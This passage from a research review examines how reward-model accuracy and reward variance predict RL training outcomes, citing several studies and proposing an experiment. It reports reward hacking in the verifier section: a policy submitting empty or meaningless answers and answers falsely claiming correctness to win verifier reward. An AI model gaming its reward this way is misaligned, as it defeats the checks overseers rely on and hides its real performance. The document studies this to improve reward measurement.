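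In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the source of the responses had a larger effect. They trained five reward models on preference pairs for the same prompts but varied the share of prompts whose responses came from the initial policy, a fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B language model. The other responses came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. A sixth, artificial reward model ranked all responses perfectly but gave them very similar rewards. They then trained the policy on each reward model.

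| Training prompts with responses from the initial policy | Accuracy on the initial policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| Artificial reward model | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

The two test sets rank the five trained reward models in almost opposite orders. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on UltraFeedback but low accuracy on the initial policy's responses worked poorly for training policies and tended to cause reward hacking. This result supports measuring under the base policy.

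The two studies probably disagree because their reward models had different flaws. Wen and colleagues reversed labels at random, which should damage a reward model about equally on every kind of response, so the source of the test responses would matter little. Razin and colleagues trained reward models on different responses. This makes a model better at judging some kinds of response than others, so the source matters a great deal. Their design is closer to usual practice, because reward models are normally trained on particular collections of responses.

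### Reward variance

The last column of the table gives the *reward variance*, which is the variance of the proxy reward over the initial policy's responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts. Razin and colleagues first normalized the reward models to put their rewards on the same scale. After one pass through the training data, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in true reward was 0.83 across the six reward models. The correlation between accuracy and that gain was −0.28 when accuracy was measured on the initial policy's responses and −0.51 when it was measured on UltraFeedback.

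The earlier formula for exponential tilting shows why variance matters. The true reward initially changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the proxy, ρσPσT, which depends on the proxy's variance, σP², as well as on the correlation. In the six-state example without visits to the exploit, a proxy equal to one tenth of the true reward has a correlation of +1 with the true reward but a covariance of 0.2. The flawed proxy has a covariance of 1.6, so the true reward initially rises eight times as fast under the flawed proxy.

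Multiplying the first proxy by ten would fix that example. But rescaling doesn't help a reward model that gives very different rewards to responses the policy never produces and nearly equal rewards to the ones it does. Even on a common scale with other reward models, its rewards still have low variance on the responses the policy produces.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to (reward variance)^(−1/3). Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore multiplies this minimum time by ten. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly, if the inaccurate model gives one good response a much higher reward than all the others.

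In the experiment, the artificial reward model did worse than less accurate ones. Even the true reward had a variance of only 0.256, and for the first couple of passes, training on a proxy raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did.

The negative correlations for accuracy depend heavily on the artificial reward model, which has perfect accuracy and the lowest variance. Among the five trained reward models, reward variance and accuracy on the initial policy's responses correlate at about 0.999, so both must predict the outcome about equally well. The experiment shows that accuracy can fail to predict the outcome when variance is very low, but it doesn't show that accuracy under the base policy is a poor predictor for ordinary reward models. Averaging accuracy and variance predicted the gain in true reward better than either alone, with a correlation of 0.94.

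High variance can also come from large mistakes. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues compared four public reward models. The one with the lowest score on *RewardBench* had the highest variance for every initial policy they tried. It raised the proxy reward the most, but this did not lead to a higher true reward. No single reward model was best for all initial policies, so a benchmark that gives every user the same ranking must be wrong for some of them.

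Reward variance explains slow learning better than it explains hacking. It matters most in short training runs, before overoptimization begins. Best-of-n doesn't depend on variance because it uses only the order of the rewards, which helps explain why accuracy predicts its results better. Low variance might also be why PPO with the Llama-based reward models hardly improved the Tulu policy. Variance is easy to measure because it requires only samples from the initial policy and their proxy scores, not true-reward labels.

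### Rare errors behind a good average

Mathematics problems are a cleaner test of rare errors, because the *verifier* (the program or model that assigns the reward) only has to compare the policy's final answer with a known one. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared verifiers on fixed sets of answers, then used some of them to train Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters.

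Verifiers made of hand-written rules were right more than 99% of the time when they accepted an answer. But they rejected many correct answers in unexpected formats, up to 22% of correct answers on the hardest dataset. Adding a small language model to recheck rejected answers raised the trained policy's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3. In this case, better verifier accuracy on a fixed test set did lead to a better policy.

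Then they fine-tuned the small model that checked answers. Among the answers that the rules had rejected, it now accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. The policy trained with this improved verifier reached only 55.6 at its best. After about 450 training steps, its reward jumped while its real performance collapsed, because it had learned to submit nearly empty or meaningless answers that the verifier accepted.

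The fixed test set consisted of capable models' attempts at the problems, so it would have contained few meaningless answers, if any. Even if 0.1% of the test answers had been meaningless and the verifier had accepted them all, its accuracy would have fallen by only 0.1 percentage points. The test set had the wrong distribution of responses, but sampling more from the base policy would have been an inefficient way to find the verifier's flaw.

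Huang, Zeng and colleagues next tested the verifiers on 13 kinds of fake answers. Answers that began with a false assurance that they were correct fooled the fine-tuned verifier 35% of the time and the original 22% of the time. But meaningless text fooled the fine-tuned verifier less often than the original, 11% compared with 21%, even though it was one of the two main exploits that emerged during policy training. The policy never hacked the original verifier in their training runs, perhaps because it was too weak to find the verifier's flaws. Testing known exploits can show that a verifier is vulnerable, but it doesn't reliably predict whether a particular policy will exploit that verifier.

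A verifier can be both accurate and resistant to hacking. One that outputs a verdict directly, without first reasoning in text, was more accurate on the fixed test set than the fine-tuned verifier, and it accepted the six kinds of fake answer in the main results at most 1.1% of the time. In training, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of those from a stronger model, with no sign of hacking.

Similar failures occur on more general tasks. *R-Align* (2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasoning before judging. They scored similarly on three benchmarks, but when each was used to train a copy of the same policy, one copy kept improving and the other's performance collapsed. This is only one pair of reward models, but it shows that training outcomes can differ greatly even when benchmark scores are close.

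One remedy is to look at a reward model's worst results instead of its average. Frick and colleagues scored each reward model on categories such as hard prompts, coding and mathematics. For nearly every measure, scores in a reward model's weakest categories predicted the human votes better than its average did, and for accuracy the correlation rose to 0.80. The improvement is small for a sample of nine reward models, but it makes sense if training exploits any weakness it can reach. The review *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) takes evidence of this kind as a reason to build leaderboards designed to find shortcomings.

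Another remedy is to weight errors by the harm they do. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that accuracy penalizes all wrong rankings equally, though some are harmless or even helpful to training. Across three families of language models, its harm-weighted versions of accuracy usually predicted the results of RLHF better than standard accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak.

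Wen and colleagues show that if the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, each unit of proxy gain from selection brings ρ² units of true gain on average. By the earlier formula for accuracy, 75% accuracy would then mean that half of the proxy gain is real. In the paper's best-of-n experiments, some combinations of rewards departed from this relation. With one reward model as the true reward, the true score hardly fell as selection got stronger, but with another, it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, including proxies of similar accuracy.

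### Models in place of the true reward

Few of these studies measure what people want. Razin and colleagues used a reward model called ArmoRM as the true reward, and the overoptimization experiments used a larger model's scores. Wen and colleagues used one of ten reward models, all the same size. Using a model as the true reward makes it practical to label every response and lets researchers control exactly how the proxy differs from the true reward.

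A response that both models wrongly score highly counts as a success, so the results may make proxies look safer than they are. Such shared errors are more likely when both models come from the same language model or when one was trained on the other's labels.

Frick and colleagues independently tested ArmoRM and eight other reward models, and their results give an idea of how far such a substitute may be from human judgement. On pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer, ArmoRM preferred the correct one only 61% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. The language model they trained with it came fifth of nine in the human votes. ArmoRM can still serve as the true reward in an experiment about how two rewards diverge, but a high ArmoRM score is weak evidence that a response is good.

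Using human evaluators instead removes some of these problems. But *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that using human approval both to train the reward model and to evaluate the policy will tend to make the reward model and the evaluation fail in the same places. For example, people who prefer confident-sounding errors will favor them in both training and evaluation.

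Tasks with checkable answers are safer, as are simulators like those Pan and colleagues used, where the true reward is a formula. Even the mathematics experiments relied on a model, GPT-4o, to judge answers during training. Its judgments closely matched people's on 1,000 ordinary answers, but that doesn't establish how well it judges the strange answers a hacking policy produces. The fall in benchmark scores is separate evidence that the hacking was real.

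### An experiment with all four distributions

To compare the four measurement distributions directly, researchers would need many proxy rewards for one task whose true reward can be checked, such as writing programs that pass hidden tests. The proxies should have different kinds of flaws, including random label errors, narrow training data and a few rare, deliberately planted exploits. All the policies should start from the same language model. Repeating the experiment with a second starting model would show whether the results carry over.

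Each proxy would then be scored on four sets of responses, each with the same number of true-reward labels. The sets would come from a wide range of models (including weak ones), the initial policy, experts, and a policy trained on that proxy. The last set should come from a short training run and be used to predict the outcome of a longer one, since otherwise the measurement would use the outcome it is supposed to predict.

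For each set, the researchers would record the correlation, accuracy, reward variance and average error. They would then run best-of-n and reinforcement learning at several strengths and measure the change in true reward from the initial policy. The number of harmful proxies each measurement fails to detect would be as important to report as its overall correlation with the outcome, because a measurement can rank most proxies well and still fail to detect the worst one.

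The main obstacle is the number of training runs needed. With 17 proxies, an observed correlation of 0.7 between a measurement and the outcome has a 95% interval of about 0.33 to 0.88. With 100 proxies, the interval narrows to about 0.58 to 0.79. Each PPO run by Malik and colleagues took two days on 16 graphics processors, so 100 runs would take about 77,000 processor-hours, compared with 55,000 for their entire project. Smaller models would need less compute but might be too weak to find the exploits.

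None of the studies discussed here ran this experiment. Razin and colleagues came closest for language models. They scored six proxies on the initial policy's responses and on a broader set, then trained policies on all six proxies, but they did not include separate sets of expert or optimized-policy responses. Gleave and colleagues' maze study compared random, expert and mixed behaviour on the same five rewards, but took no measurements under policies trained on those rewards.
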